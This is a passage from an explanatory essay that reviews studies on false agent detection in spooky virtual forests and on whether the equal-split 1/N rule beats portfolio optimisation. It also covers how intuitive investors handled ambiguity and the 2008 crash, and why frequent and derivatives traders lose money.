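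This shows how easily people can make false detections, but not why. Tratner acknowledged that the researchers had told the students to look out for agents, and that the forest was spooky and full of ambiguous sights and sounds. The study had no friendlier forest for comparison, so it can't separate the effects of fear and expectation. False detections were unrelated to belief in supernatural agents, contrary to the researchers' main hypothesis.

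Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024), in *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, designed a more direct test in which the agents themselves were the threat. Participants spent five minutes in a dark, foggy virtual forest and pressed a button whenever they detected a being. One group was told that the beings were hostile, and the other that they were neutral. Both groups received the same information about how many beings to expect, but there were none.

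The analysis covered 199 people. Those who expected hostile beings were more anxious, scoring 18.8 on average compared with 16.5 on a scale from 9 to 45. They also made more false detections, 4.9 compared with 3.1. The gap was large, but people varied so much that the difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.06). One participant pressed the button 61 times, but excluding them made little difference to the result.

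Szymanek and colleagues conclude that their study does not support a threat effect. The study does not rule one out either, because a separate test could not show that the effect was too small to matter. People who reported more anxiety also made more false detections in general. Fear may have caused the false detections, but the detections may also have caused the fear, because people filled in the anxiety questionnaire after leaving the forest.

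Most of the false detections came from sounds. When participants described their experiences afterwards, they mentioned sounds 161 times and sights 57 times. Some had mistaken their own virtual footsteps for somebody else's. Others had heard something but not pressed the button, because they thought only a visible being counted, and later regretted it. The study may therefore have undercounted false alarms caused by sounds, the kind most relevant to a walker who hears a noise.

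The descriptions of the beings influenced what people imagined. Participants who expected hostile beings described predatory animals and figures like Slenderman, a faceless monster from internet horror stories. Some of those who expected neutral beings described forest fairies. Only three people said they had seen a being, so these differences may come from how people interpreted a sound or remembered it later.

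### Studies that did find an effect of threat

Maij and colleagues cite several earlier studies that support the opposite conclusion. In a 2012 experiment by Prinz and Seidel, people were more likely to mistake a rope for a snake while listening to frightening music. Hoskin, Hunter and Woodruff found in 2014 that threatening pictures led people with anxious personalities to hear more speech that was not there, though the pictures had no such effect on participants overall. In 2015, Nieuwboer and colleagues found that people saw more intention behind threatening events, such as a volcanic eruption, than behind harmless ones, such as a sunset. Szymanek and colleagues add that in 2021 van Elk reported more false detections under threat.

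These studies measure quite different things. Someone who sees intention behind a volcano is explaining an event they perceive correctly, not mistaking the volcano for an animal. Judging the rope is closer to the walker's problem, because people had to decide whether they were looking at something dangerous. Maij's participants mostly looked for a walking figure or listened for a voice reading out numbers, neither of which is much of a threat. Fear could make people quicker to see snakes without making them quicker to see agents in general.

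Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025), in *Belief as explanation*, are more dismissive, arguing that almost 30 years of research have produced no evidence for the hyperactive device and that people tend to assume there is no agent when the signs are unclear. They note that people tend to see faces in clouds and other objects, but that the brain corrects this mistake within about a quarter of a second and people rarely conclude that the object is alive. In their view, people believe in gods because they want explanations for important events such as droughts, and it takes conscious effort to think about a god's mind.

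Atkinson argued in 2024 that critics had confused using the theory to explain how religious belief began with using it to explain how that belief persists. Willard and Russell-Wilks reply that both uses depend on people over-detecting agents, and that nobody has shown they do. This is a strong objection to the theory of religion, but a mistake that lasts a quarter of a second may still make a walker jump, even if it never becomes a belief.

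### How far laboratory fear can go

Average anxiety in Maij's virtual basement was still below the middle of the scale. Participants had chosen to be there and knew that nothing there could hurt them. Researchers cannot ethically make people believe that a predator is about to attack, and they often leave out the people who would be most afraid. Szymanek and colleagues, for instance, did not invite anyone with high baseline anxiety or heart disease into their forest.

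Real danger could therefore have an effect that these experiments missed. But if a hyperactive device responds to the slightest hint of a threat, horror music or a story about hostile beings should have produced a clear effect, and neither did. This counts heavily against the strong version of the theory, though fear may still have a weaker effect on perception.

Cautious behaviour does not depend on either version of the forest claim. A wagtail that flies away from a biologist is reacting to someone who is really there. None of the virtual forests tested whether people would run, because people pressed a button only to report that a being seemed to be present. Someone who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a hostile being is present would be right not to press the button, but in a real forest they would also be right to leave.

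## Dividing money equally: a simple rule against portfolio optimisation

A walker who runs from any loud noise ignores most of the information in it, but may still be right to run. The 1/N rule, which divides an investor's money equally among N investments, is just as crude. *1/N*, by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), opens with a three-investment version of the rule, the advice of a fourth-century rabbi, Issac bar Aha, to keep a third of one's wealth in land, a third in merchandise and a third "ready to hand".

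The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer expects dividing money equally to beat careful calculation, which would count against the view that heuristics suit threats but fail in finance. Volz and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Cognitive processes in decisions under risk are not the same*, argue that calculation is enough in a small world such as roulette, where the player knows every option, outcome and probability. Deciding which share to buy takes place in a large world, where they say simple rules are indispensable.

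They think a rule that ignores information can be more accurate than the best available calculation, even for someone with unlimited time and a fast computer, because the calculation relies on past data that may mislead. But they do not think simple rules are always better. They call a rule ecologically rational when it suits the environment in which someone uses it. They expect 1/N to do well when returns are hard to predict, there are many investments to choose from and the record of past returns is short.

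### What optimisation requires

The main rival to 1/N is mean-variance optimisation, which the economist Harry Markowitz published in 1952. This method selects the mix of investments with the best balance between a high average return and a low variance (the square of the standard deviation). Suppose two funds each return 6 per cent a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and their returns are independent. An investor who puts half the money in each still expects 6 per cent, but the standard deviation falls to 20/√2, or about 14.1 points, because the two funds seldom have their worst years together.

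A mean-variance investor chooses the mix that maximises

average return − (a/2) × variance

where a measures how much the investor dislikes risk. If the only choice is between a savings account and one share fund, the best fraction of the money to put in the fund is

(fund's average return − savings rate) / (a × variance)

Suppose a is 4, and the fund beats the savings rate by 5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The answer is 0.05/(4 × 0.04), or 31 per cent.

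With more funds, the investor also needs the correlation between every pair. That means 25 averages, 25 variances and 300 correlations for 25 funds, and 1,325 figures in all for 50 funds. The 1/N rule needs none of these figures, which investors usually estimate from past returns because nobody knows the true values.

Average returns are especially hard to estimate. If yearly returns have a standard deviation of 20 points, an average taken over 25 years has a standard error of 20/√25, or 4 points. Cutting the standard error to 1 point takes 400 years of data. A fund that really beats the savings rate by 5 points could easily appear to beat it by 1 point or by 9, and an investor using the formula would then put 6 per cent or 56 per cent of the money into it.

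Checking prices more often improves estimates of variances and correlations but hardly improves estimates of average returns, because average growth over 25 years depends only on the first and last prices. This fits the conclusion of DeMiguel and colleagues that errors in average returns do much more harm than errors in the other estimates.

They give an extreme example with two funds that both return 8 per cent on average, have a standard deviation of 20 points and move almost in step, with a correlation of 0.99. The best mix is half in each. Now suppose an investor mistakenly estimates the first fund's return at 9 per cent. For two equally volatile funds, the formula divides the money in proportion to

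first fund: 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08

second fund: 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91

These add up to 0.17, so the investor should apparently put 1.08/0.17, or 635 per cent, of the money in the first fund and −535 per cent in the second. With $10,000, that means borrowing $53,500 worth of the second fund, selling it and buying $63,500 worth of the first. Both funds really return 8 per cent on average, so the investor still earns that, but the standard deviation rises from 20 percentage points to about 26.

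If the correlation were 0.5, the same mistake would lead to a harmless split of 59 to 41 per cent. Small errors are most dangerous when investments are similar, because the formula then treats a tiny difference in estimated returns as an almost riskless profit.

### When it helps to ignore the data

Statisticians explain how ignoring data can improve a forecast by separating two sources of error. Bias is a consistent tendency to miss in one direction, and variance is the amount by which estimates change with whatever data the forecaster happens to have. The average squared error is

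bias² + variance

Suppose five funds have true average returns of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 per cent. If an investor estimates each average from 25 years of data, the estimates are unbiased but have a standard error of 4 points, which gives a variance of 16. If a second investor assumes that all five return 8 per cent, the estimates have no variance but are wrong by 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 points, which gives an average squared error of 2. The false assumption therefore produces an eighth of the squared error, and the first investor would need 200 years of data to match it.

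An investor who uses 1/N doesn't need to know the 8 per cent. If all the funds have the same average return and variance, and every pair has the same correlation, an equal split is the best mix whatever the average is.

An investor can compromise by starting from 8 per cent and moving one-ninth of the way towards each fund's past average, which reduces the squared error to about 1.8. This technique is known as shrinkage, and several of 1/N's rivals use it. But the improvement is small, and choosing the right amount of shrinkage requires some idea of how much the funds really differ.

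### Fourteen models against one rule

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal's *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), the published version of the 2006 draft, compares 1/N with 14 optimising models on seven sets of real returns. Some models use shrinkage, and others forbid investors to sell borrowed shares. The researchers estimated each model's inputs from past returns, typically over five or ten years, recorded how its portfolio did in the next month, then moved forward a month and repeated the process.

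They judged the portfolios by three measures. The Sharpe ratio divides the average return above the savings rate by the standard deviation, much like the ratio Haghani and Dewey used to compare their coin with shares. The certainty-equivalent return is the safe return that an investor would like as much as the portfolio. Turnover is the amount of trading a portfolio requires. None of the 14 models was consistently better than 1/N on any of these measures.

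Volz and Gigerenzer go further by writing that 1/N "consistently performed better" than mean-variance optimisation. But a model that does not consistently beat 1/N may still beat it in some of the datasets. DeMiguel and colleagues had written in their draft that they meant to use the rule only as a benchmark, not to advocate it.

In *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the study on six of the datasets, with returns up to 2023. The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios for 1/N and for the basic mean-variance method. The hindsight column uses the mix that turned out best over the whole period.

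| Investments | 1/N | Optimised with hindsight | Optimised on the previous ten years | Optimised on all earlier data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten S&P 500 sectors and the US market | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Ten US industries and the US market | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Eight countries and a world index | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| The US market and two portfolios based on company size and value | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
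| Twenty portfolios sorted by size and value, and the US market | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| The same 21 and three further portfolios | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

Optimisation always beats 1/N with hindsight, but when it can use only the previous ten years of data, it does worse than 1/N in four of the six datasets. For the US industries, its Sharpe ratio falls from 0.55 to 0.06. This is overfitting, which means basing a choice on chance patterns in past data that will not recur.

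When Gelmini and Uberti used all the earlier data, optimisation did better than 1/N in four datasets. This took only a few decades of returns, but the method was hardly practical because, for the US industries, it required monthly trades worth on average 34 times the whole portfolio, compared with about 2 per cent for 1/N.

No strategy consistently beat 1/N. Using ten years of data, the original 14 or so strategies had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than 1/N in 19 cases, up from 5 in the 2009 study, and a significantly higher certainty-equivalent return in 12, up from 2. Gelmini and Uberti attribute the increase to more volatile markets. However, by the same standard, 1/N also had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than one of these strategies in 19 cases. Some optimising strategies clearly suit some datasets, but an investor would have to know in advance which strategy to use.

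### Where the 500 years come from

DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that mean-variance optimisation needs about 3,000 months of data to beat 1/N with 25 investments, and about 6,000 months with 50. Volz and Gigerenzer cite the second figure as 500 years.

Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, show where such numbers come from. For N investments and T months of data, with both numbers large, an optimised portfolio achieves roughly this fraction of the best possible Sharpe ratio:

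√[(1 − N/T) / (1 + (N/T)/S²)]

Here S is the best possible monthly Sharpe ratio. Yuan and Zhou set it at 0.144, close to the ratio for the S&P 500. The table applies their formula to different amounts of data.

| Years of data | Fraction achieved with 25 investments | Fraction achieved with 50 investments |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 17% |
| 50 | 57% | 43% |
| 100 | 70% | 57% |
| 267 | 85% | 75% |
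| 533 | 92% | 85% |

Yuan and Zhou assume that 1/N achieves 85 per cent of the best possible ratio. Optimisation therefore catches up after about 267 years with 25 investments and 533 years with 50, close to the original estimates.

The answer depends heavily on the 85 per cent figure. If 1/N achieved only half of the best possible ratio, optimisation with 25 investments would catch up after 433 months, or 36 years, by the same formula.

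Yuan and Zhou give a good reason to think that 1/N can come close to the best possible portfolio. Suppose a single factor, such as the overall market, drives all shares, and each share also has random movements of its own. With an equal split, the random movements mostly cancel out. If they are independent and have a standard deviation of 30 points for each share, their combined standard deviation in a portfolio of 100 shares is only 3 points. The investor is left with almost pure exposure to the market, which has the highest Sharpe ratio in this model. In simulations where the best possible yearly ratio was 0.5, 1/N achieved 0.41 with five shares and 0.49 with 50.

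They also tried the rule on random selections from the S&P 500 between 1957 and 2021. With 50 shares, the yearly Sharpe ratio averaged 0.56, compared with 0.49 for the index, although this ignores the cost of the monthly trading needed to keep the holdings equal. But real shares do not fit the single-factor model exactly. When Yuan and Zhou sorted the same companies into groups by size, the best mix of ten groups, chosen with hindsight, had a ratio of 0.97. A better mix than 1/N therefore existed, even if no investor could have achieved the full improvement at the time.

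*In Defense of Portfolio Optimisation*, by Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, objects that DeMiguel and colleagues kept the Sharpe ratios fixed while increasing the number of investments. A longer list usually contains more varied investments, which gives an optimiser more scope to improve the portfolio. When Allen and colleagues divided US shares into 48 industries instead of five, the average correlation between industries fell from 0.80 to 0.58, and the best monthly Sharpe ratio rose from 0.16 to 0.37. Some of that rise is probably hindsight, because the best mix for past data can only improve as the list gets longer. Still, the objection suggests that the 500-year figure reflects one set of assumptions more than a general fact about markets.

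The calculation also supports Gigerenzer's thesis less than it seems to. Yuan and Zhou's formula assumes that returns follow the same pattern forever, with no new companies and no unfamiliar kinds of crisis. Under these assumptions, optimisation does badly only because the investor has too little data. The investor faces ambiguity about the average returns, but the list of possibilities is complete. So 1/N can beat optimisation without a large world, and with enough data optimisation would eventually overtake it.

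Gigerenzer can reply that real investors never get enough data. In his book *Risk Savvy*, he points out that 500 years of returns would help only if the same shares, and the stock market, were still around. The large world matters here because old data lose their value as companies and markets change.

### Investors who can forecast

Markowitz wanted investors to combine statistics with judgement, not to treat recent averages as forecasts. Collins's *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* describes an objection along these lines by Kritzman, Page and Turkington. In February 2009, the S&P 500 had returned −5.66 per cent over the previous five years, while a major bond index had returned about 3 per cent. An investor who used these figures as forecasts would have sold all their shares at about the time when, according to the PBS column, a herding instinct was leading people to do the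 same.

Allen and colleagues asked how good a forecaster has to be for optimisation to beat dividing money equally. They simulated an investor with either almost no skill or modest skill. Modest skill meant a correlation of 0.07 between forecasts and results, or predicting the direction of a return correctly about 53.5 per cent of the time. The investor chose among 10, 100 or 500 shares using five years of data. The researchers ran each simulation 1,000 times.

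With almost no skill, 1/N had the higher Sharpe ratio for every number of shares. With modest skill, optimisation did at least as well as 1/N, and with 500 shares its ratio was more than five times as high. A well-known rule of thumb in fund management explains why slight skill can be so valuable:

information ratio = skill × √(number of shares)

The information ratio is like a Sharpe ratio, but measures the investor's performance relative to a benchmark. A skill of 0.07 gives a ratio of 0.22 with 10 shares and 1.57 with 500, because errors tend to cancel out across many forecasts. The rule assumes that the forecasts are independent. Someone who is too optimistic about one bank will probably be too optimistic about the others, so 500 real forecasts would give a ratio below 1.57.

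Investors may also struggle to tell whether they have the skill. A person who makes one forecast a month and is right 53.5 per cent of the time would need about 800 forecasts, or nearly 70 years, to be reasonably confident that they were doing better than guessing. A fund that makes hundreds of forecasts a month could find out much sooner.

Allen and colleagues then tested optimisation on real shares from 2000 to 2014, using simple forecasts based on one variable at a time, such as recent price rises or dividends. In Europe, the optimised portfolios typically had three to four times the Sharpe ratio of 1/N. In the United States, they had about double the ratio on average, but few of the differences were statistically significant. The researchers used only variables that earlier studies had identified, which reduces the danger of choosing them with hindsight. They modelled a $500 million fund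 that could choose from thousands of shares and bet against them, so the results are weak evidence of what a private saver could achieve.

### Using less data, then calculating

Another reply is to reduce the number of estimates, since too many are harmful. In *Optimal Portfolio Size under Parameter Uncertainty*, Lassance, Vanderveken and Vrins (2025) first decide how many investments to use, then select that many and optimise only among them. Adding an investment creates opportunities but also requires more estimates. For typical correlations between shares, they find that the best number of investments is slightly below half the number of months of data. With ten years of monthly returns, an investor should therefore use fewer than 60 investments, even if 100 are available.

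Lassance and colleagues tested this on seven datasets of about 100 investments each, using ten simple ways of choosing which investments to keep. The smaller portfolios significantly outperformed portfolios holding all the investments in almost 90 per cent of cases. With some of the selection methods, the smaller portfolios also consistently beat 1/N. These results support Gigerenzer's view that ignoring information can improve a decision, but they count against Volz and Gigerenzer's stronger claim that statistics is of little value under uncertainty, since Lassance and colleagues used statistics to work out how much to ignore.

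Yuan and Zhou found that combining 1/N with an optimised portfolio beat 1/N alone when there were few investments relative to the amount of data. With many investments, they improved on 1/N by adding portfolios that exploit known patterns in returns or forecasts from machine learning. They warn that these patterns may not last. Platanakis, in *Horses for Courses*, uses mean-variance optimisation for allocating money among types of asset and 1/N for choosing shares. This seems sensible because types of asset are few and differ greatly, while individual shares are numerous and similar.

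Researchers who know past returns can keep adjusting a method until it beats 1/N, so published successes may be partly luck. Collins cites a 2018 paper by Hsu and colleagues, which suggests that nearly all the studies favouring optimisation have this problem, and that most of the advantage disappears once researchers correct for it. Collins used to tell Gigerenzer's version of the story. After reading some of this literature he decided to stop citing the 500-year figure, but he still thinks that nobody has clearly shown complex methods to be better. That is a fair reading of the evidence for an investor with no forecasting skill, though Allen and colleagues make a good case for calculation when the investor has some.

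### How Markowitz invested his own money

Gigerenzer likes to say that Markowitz himself relied on 1/N. In the version Collins quotes from *Risk Savvy*, Markowitz ignored his prize-winning method when he invested for retirement and, on a hunch, split his money equally.

This is roughly true of the 1950s. Jason Zweig, who interviewed Markowitz in late 1997, gives the details in *What Harry Markowitz Meant*. Soon after publishing his theory, Markowitz had to divide his pension contributions between a bond fund and a share fund. He imagined his grief if shares soared and he owned none, or if they crashed and he had everything in them, so he put half in each fund to minimise his future regret.

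In 2009 he said he had changed his approach and now spread his money among types of asset in proportions like those of efficient portfolios he had seen. According to a Firstlinks article, he eventually returned to equal amounts of bonds and shares, but for different reasons. He thought many shares were overvalued, and he wanted his wife to have enough to live on if he died and the share market went to zero.

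His first decision was a poor test of 1/N because he had only two funds to choose from, and Volz and Gigerenzer expect the rule to do best when there are many. He split his money equally twice, once after imagining regret and once after considering prices and his age, so a portfolio reveals little about the thinking behind it.

### A simple rule is not a gut feeling

1/N works by ignoring the investor's opinions, so its success is no evidence that hunches about funds are reliable. A gut feeling that one fund will return 9 per cent and another 8 is the kind of estimate that led to the 635 per cent holding, though few people would act on it so drastically.

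Following the rule can mean acting against intuition. Suppose an investor has $3,000 in each of four funds, and one doubles while the others stay the same. The total is now $15,000, so each fund should hold $3,750. The investor has to sell $2,250 of the fund that has just done best and buy $750 of each of the others. Most of Lejarraga and colleagues' participants tended to do the reverse.

The rule also doesn't cover how much money to put at risk. An investor who divides $12,000 equally among four share funds may still need some of it for next month's rent. Many of the coin players similarly misjudged how much to stake.

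Even the value of N is open to interpretation. Collins asks whether someone choosing among two bonds and three shares should count five investments or two types. Counting five puts 60 per cent of the money in shares, and counting two puts 50 per cent. Researchers mostly tested 1/N on sensible lists of investments, many of which were already broad portfolios, but ordinary savers have to use whatever list they are given.

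In 2001, the economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler found that many people in workplace pension plans divide their contributions evenly among the funds on offer, and that the mix of funds affects how much they hold in shares. An equal split puts 80 per cent in shares if a plan offers four share funds and one bond fund, but only 20 per cent if it offers one share fund and four bond funds. DeMiguel and colleagues cite a later study by Huberman and Jiang, in which people chose only a few of the available funds and tended to divide their money evenly among those, though less so when they used more funds. Choosing a few funds first may weaken the influence of the plan's mix of funds, but two employees of the same age and savings could still take very different risks because their employers offered different funds.

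## Private investors who rely on intuition

In *The Role of Intuition and Reasoning in Driving Aversion to Risk and Ambiguity*, Butler, Guiso and Jappelli (2011) asked investors how they made decisions, to identify those who followed hunches. To see how well hunches served them, they also measured the investors' attitudes to risk and ambiguity and followed their accounts through the crash of 2008. They suggest that intuition gives people an advantage when the odds are unclear, which would mean the common claim is wrong about investors.

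### Who relies on intuition

In the summer of 2007, interviewers asked 1,686 Italian customers of the bank Unicredit, all with at least €10,000 there, whether they usually decided quickly by intuition, reasoned carefully about every alternative, or did a bit of both. Fifteen per cent chose intuition, 43 per cent reasoning and 42 per cent both.

The interviewers also described Ellsberg's two urns, with an imaginary prize of €1,000. About 52 per cent of the investors preferred the urn with known odds, 13 per cent preferred the one with unknown odds, and about a quarter had no preference. Compared with investors who used both intuition and careful reasoning, intuitive investors were about 13 percentage points less likely to be ambiguity averse, and careful reasoners were more likely to be.

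The results for risk were less clear. One question offered a choice between keeping a secure wage and taking a job that might double it or cut it by a third. Careful reasoners were 8 points more likely than people who used both methods to be in the most cautious group. Intuitive investors were slightly less cautious than people who used both, but that difference could easily be due to chance. People who disliked risk also tended to dislike ambiguity, but richer investors were less averse to risk and more averse to ambiguity.

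All this depends on how people describe themselves. The question was also about decisions in general, and someone who chooses restaurants by intuition may still spend a week studying a fund's charges.

Butler and colleagues used a different measure in two online experiments with 1,306 students in Rome, who had a chance of winning real money. They timed how long each student took to answer two questions about urns, and counted the fastest quarter as intuitive and the slowest quarter as deliberative. In the first experiment, the intuitive students took 17 seconds on average and the deliberative students took 75. The intuitive students were again less likely to be ambiguity averse than the middle half, by 9 percentage points in the first experiment and 12 in the second.

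Carelessness could make fast students look less ambiguity averse, because a student who clicked at random would seldom pick the known urn twice, but it can't explain how often they picked the unknown urn twice in the second experiment. Each question there had three possible answers (the known urn, the unknown urn or no preference), so a student clicking at random would pick the unknown urn both times in only one case out of nine. Of all students, 17 per cent did this, and the fast ones were 11 percentage points more likely to do it than the middle group.

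Speed and self-description are related, but they identify rather different people as intuitive. Only 5 or 6 per cent of the students called themselves intuitive. Butler and colleagues put less trust in these answers because students learn to think of themselves as careful reasoners. This is a fair worry, but bank customers may also like to think of themselves as careful, and the results for investors rest entirely on what they told the interviewers. Speed is also an imperfect measure, since a student who had learned about Ellsberg's urns in a lecture could answer at once without using intuition.

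### Making people trust their intuition

A link between intuition and tolerance of ambiguity could run in either direction. In *Manipulating Reliance on Intuition Reduces Risk and Ambiguity Aversion*, Butler, Guiso and Jappelli (2013) tried to change how much people relied on intuition and see whether their attitudes to risk and ambiguity changed too. They recruited about 300 Americans online and asked some to describe two occasions when their intuition had been right, and others to describe ten. Most people can easily think of two, but finding ten is hard and may remind them of times when their intuition was wrong.

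Everyone then chose between bets on a digit in the California state lottery, which has known odds, and bets on the last digit of the temperature in Sacramento. Men who had described two occasions were about 30 percentage points less likely to be ambiguity averse than men who had described ten. They also valued an even chance of winning $10 at about $2 more. The task had no detectable effect on women.

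Butler and colleagues expected a weaker effect on women, because women in their student experiments had already reported relying more on intuition. But the two groups hardly differed until the researchers separated men from women, and a result that appears in only half of a small sample needs to be replicated. The task may also have made men more confident in general. A man who has just remembered two good decisions might take more risks even if he thinks each one through.

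### Four decks of cards

Someone can be comfortable with risk and still be bad at judging it. Butler and colleagues tested performance with the Iowa Gambling Task, which Antoine Bechara and others introduced in 1994. The player turns over cards one at a time from four decks, winning or losing points. Only two decks are profitable in the long run, which the player has to discover by trying them. The game ends after 100 cards, but the player doesn't know that.

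In an earlier version of the 2011 paper, Butler and colleagues describe how Bechara's team gave the task to patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in emotion. These patients could reason and calculate normally, but they kept choosing from the bad decks even though they said they knew they were losing money. In healthy players, skin measurements showed signs of stress after only about ten cards, when they were about to choose from a bad deck. After about 50 cards, they mostly chose from the good decks.

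Butler and colleagues see a close connection between emotion and intuition, and take these results as a sign that intuition helps people deal with uncertainty. The experiments suggest that people need some emotional response to do well at the task, but it doesn't follow that healthy people who rely more on intuition will do better than those who rely on it less.

About 170 of the students from Rome played the card game in a laboratory. They started with 2,000 points, worth €10, and kept whatever they had at the end. Ten cards from a good deck gained 250 points overall, and ten from a bad deck lost 100. The researchers classified the students by their speed in the earlier experiments, so their play in the card game did not affect who counted as intuitive.

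The table compares the intuitive and deliberative students with the middle group, after allowing for differences such as age, sex and family income. A positive number means those students chose from the good decks more often than the middle group did.

| Cards | Intuitive students (percentage points) | Deliberative students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | +8 | 0 |
| 11–20 | +5 | −1 |
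| 21–30 | +6 | +3 |
| 31–40 | +5 | −5 |
| 41–50 | +10 | −2 |
| 51–60 | +8 | +2 |
| 61–70 | +5 | +3 |
| 71–80 | +11 | −5 |
| 81–90 | +12 | +4 |
| 91–100 | +3 | +6 |
| All 100 | +7 | +1 |

The intuitive students' lead of 7 points over the whole game is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is not worth much money. Taking seven cards from good decks instead of bad ones gains about 245 points, or €1.20.

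The lead also does not look much like the result of faster learning. If intuitive students were better at sensing which decks were good, they should have started level with the others and gradually moved ahead. Instead they were 8 points ahead in the first ten cards, when nobody could have learned much. They chose from good decks about 52 per cent of the time in that stretch, roughly what random clicking would achieve, while the deliberative students did so about 46 per cent of the time. By the last ten cards the deliberative students were slightly ahead.

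These comparisons are rough, because the analysis includes only 143 students and probably only a few dozen of them were intuitive. In five of the ten blocks, the intuitive students' lead over the middle group could easily have been due to chance. The deliberative students also did no worse than the middle group overall, which is odd, because if relying on intuition helps, the people who rely on it least should do worst.

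Even if intuition helps with the cards, choosing shares is a different problem. The students turned over a card about every four seconds, saw the result immediately, and could count on the good decks staying good. Someone who buys a share fund may wait years to find out whether it was a good choice.

### Selling before the crash

To study real investments, Butler and colleagues obtained monthly records of the bank customers' holdings from December 2006 to October 2009. They compared how often people sold shares before and after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. The main analysis covers 609 investors.

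| | Intuitive investors who sold in an average month | Other investors who sold in an average month |
|---|---|---|
| Before the collapse | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| After the collapse | 4.1% | 3.9% |

The average intuitive investor sold shares in about 1.5 of the 21 months before the collapse, compared with 1.2 for the others. Differences in wealth, education or financial knowledge did not explain the gap. It was larger, at 2.5 percentage points, among people who had accounts only at Unicredit and so could not have been buying shares through another bank. After the collapse, the two groups sold at about the same rate.

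Butler and colleagues conclude that intuitive investors were better at timing the market. But the analysis measures only whether people sold. A sale in January 2007, some 20 months before Lehman collapsed, counts as much as a sale in August 2008. The same records contain the value of each investor's holdings and the money moving in and out, which should be enough to estimate returns. The paper doesn't report returns or who bought shares again before prices recovered.

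Intuitive people may also be quicker to trade. Someone who acts on a first impression will probably sell more often in any market, and may buy more often too. The similar rates after the collapse seem to count against this, since a general readiness to trade should have continued, but the evidence is weak. The gap between the groups shrank by 1.2 points, from 1.4 to 0.2. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of that change is about 0.9 points, so the change could easily be due to chance.

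The paper's explanation also fits awkwardly with its findings about attitudes. *Risk, Ambiguity and Intuition* describes the months before the collapse as a time of great ambiguity, and intuitive investors minded ambiguity least, which should have made them more willing to stay. Perhaps they sensed trouble intuitively, but if they had held on to their shares instead, the same theory could have explained that as tolerance of ambiguity.

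Finally, the hundreds of investors in the survey all went through the same market and the same crash. If shares had kept rising through 2008, those who sold early would have looked nervous. Lejarraga and colleagues' more cautious participants were lucky in the same way.

### What frequent traders earn

In *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, Brad Barber and Terrance Odean (2000) found that private investors who traded often earned less than those who traded rarely, which suggests that the frequent traders did not have a reliable feel for the market. They examined 66,465 US households with accounts at a discount broker between 1991 and 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4 per cent a year after costs, compared with 18.5 per cent for those that traded least and 17.9 per cent for the market. At these rates, $10,000 grows in six years to about $19,100 for the frequent trader and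 $27,700 for the infrequent one.

Before costs, the two groups earned about the same. The frequent traders' choices were therefore not much worse than other people's, but they paid commissions and other dealing costs far more often. Barber and Odean blame overconfidence. Investors who overrate their judgement expect each trade to earn more than it costs, so they trade too much. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the households relied on intuition, because they could have been overconfident about either hunches or long calculations.

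Day traders, who buy and sell within a day, do even worse. Patankar and Rath (2026) summarise several studies of them in *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)*. Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti followed Brazilians who took up day trading in futures, contracts whose value depends on the later level of a share index. Of those who continued for more than 300 days, 97 per cent lost money, and only 1.1 per cent earned more than the Brazilian minimum wage. They did not improve with practice. Kuo and Lin likewise found that experience did not reduce the losses of 3,470 day traders in Taiwan. These traders saw their results within hours, so slow feedback can't be the only reason investors fail to learn.

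### India's derivatives traders

Patankar and Rath work for India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI). Their latest figures, for the year to March 2026, cover 7.9 million individuals who traded futures and options, about 90 per cent of all such traders in the country. Nearly all of them traded options. The buyer of an option might pay a small sum for the right to a payment if a share index ends the week above a certain level. If it doesn't, the buyer loses the whole sum. Most trading in index options was in contracts that expired the same day.

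After costs, 87.7 per cent of these people lost money. That percentage alone can make traders look worse than they are. For example, an option that costs ₹100 and pays ₹1,000 one time in ten is a fair bet, but nine out of ten buyers lose. These traders, however, also lost money as a group, about ₹117,000 each on average. Those who lost were ₹147,000 worse off on average, while the much smaller number who gained made an average of only ₹122,000.

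Costs account for less of the losses here than they did for the US households. Even before costs, 82.1 per cent of the Indian traders lost money, and costs made up only about a quarter of the traders' total loss of ₹917 billion. Most of the lost money went to whoever was on the other side of their trades. Before costs, firms trading with their own money gained ₹445 billion from Indian futures and options that year, and foreign funds gained ₹139 billion. Almost all of these profits went to businesses that used computer programs to place at least some of their orders.

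The private trader is in much the same position as So8res's tennis bettor, who has to wonder why the bookmaker is offering the bet. Careful reasoning might not help much unless it persuades the trader to stay out of the market, because someone who spends an hour on a calculation can still lose to a firm with better data and faster computers.

### Overconfidence or arithmetic?

In *The minds inside a derivatives account* (2026), from India's National Institute of Securities Markets, the institute's dean, Rachana Baid, uses a companion study by SEBI to argue that psychological biases explain derivatives traders' losses. Of people who had traded for one year, 91 per cent made losses, compared with 96.5 per cent of those who had traded for four years running. Baid takes the higher rate as a sign that traders grow more confident in their ability without getting better.

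They may well be overconfident, but if the figures are totals of each person's results over several years, arithmetic could produce the same pattern. Someone who always bets the same amount on tails with Haghani and Dewey's coin has a 60 per cent chance of being behind after one flip and about a 98 per cent chance after 101. The chance rises because luck is less likely to make up for bad odds over many flips, not because the player has become worse at the game or more sure of winning. Patankar and Rath, who counted each year's results separately, found that new and experienced traders were almost equally likely to lose in each of the two years they compared.

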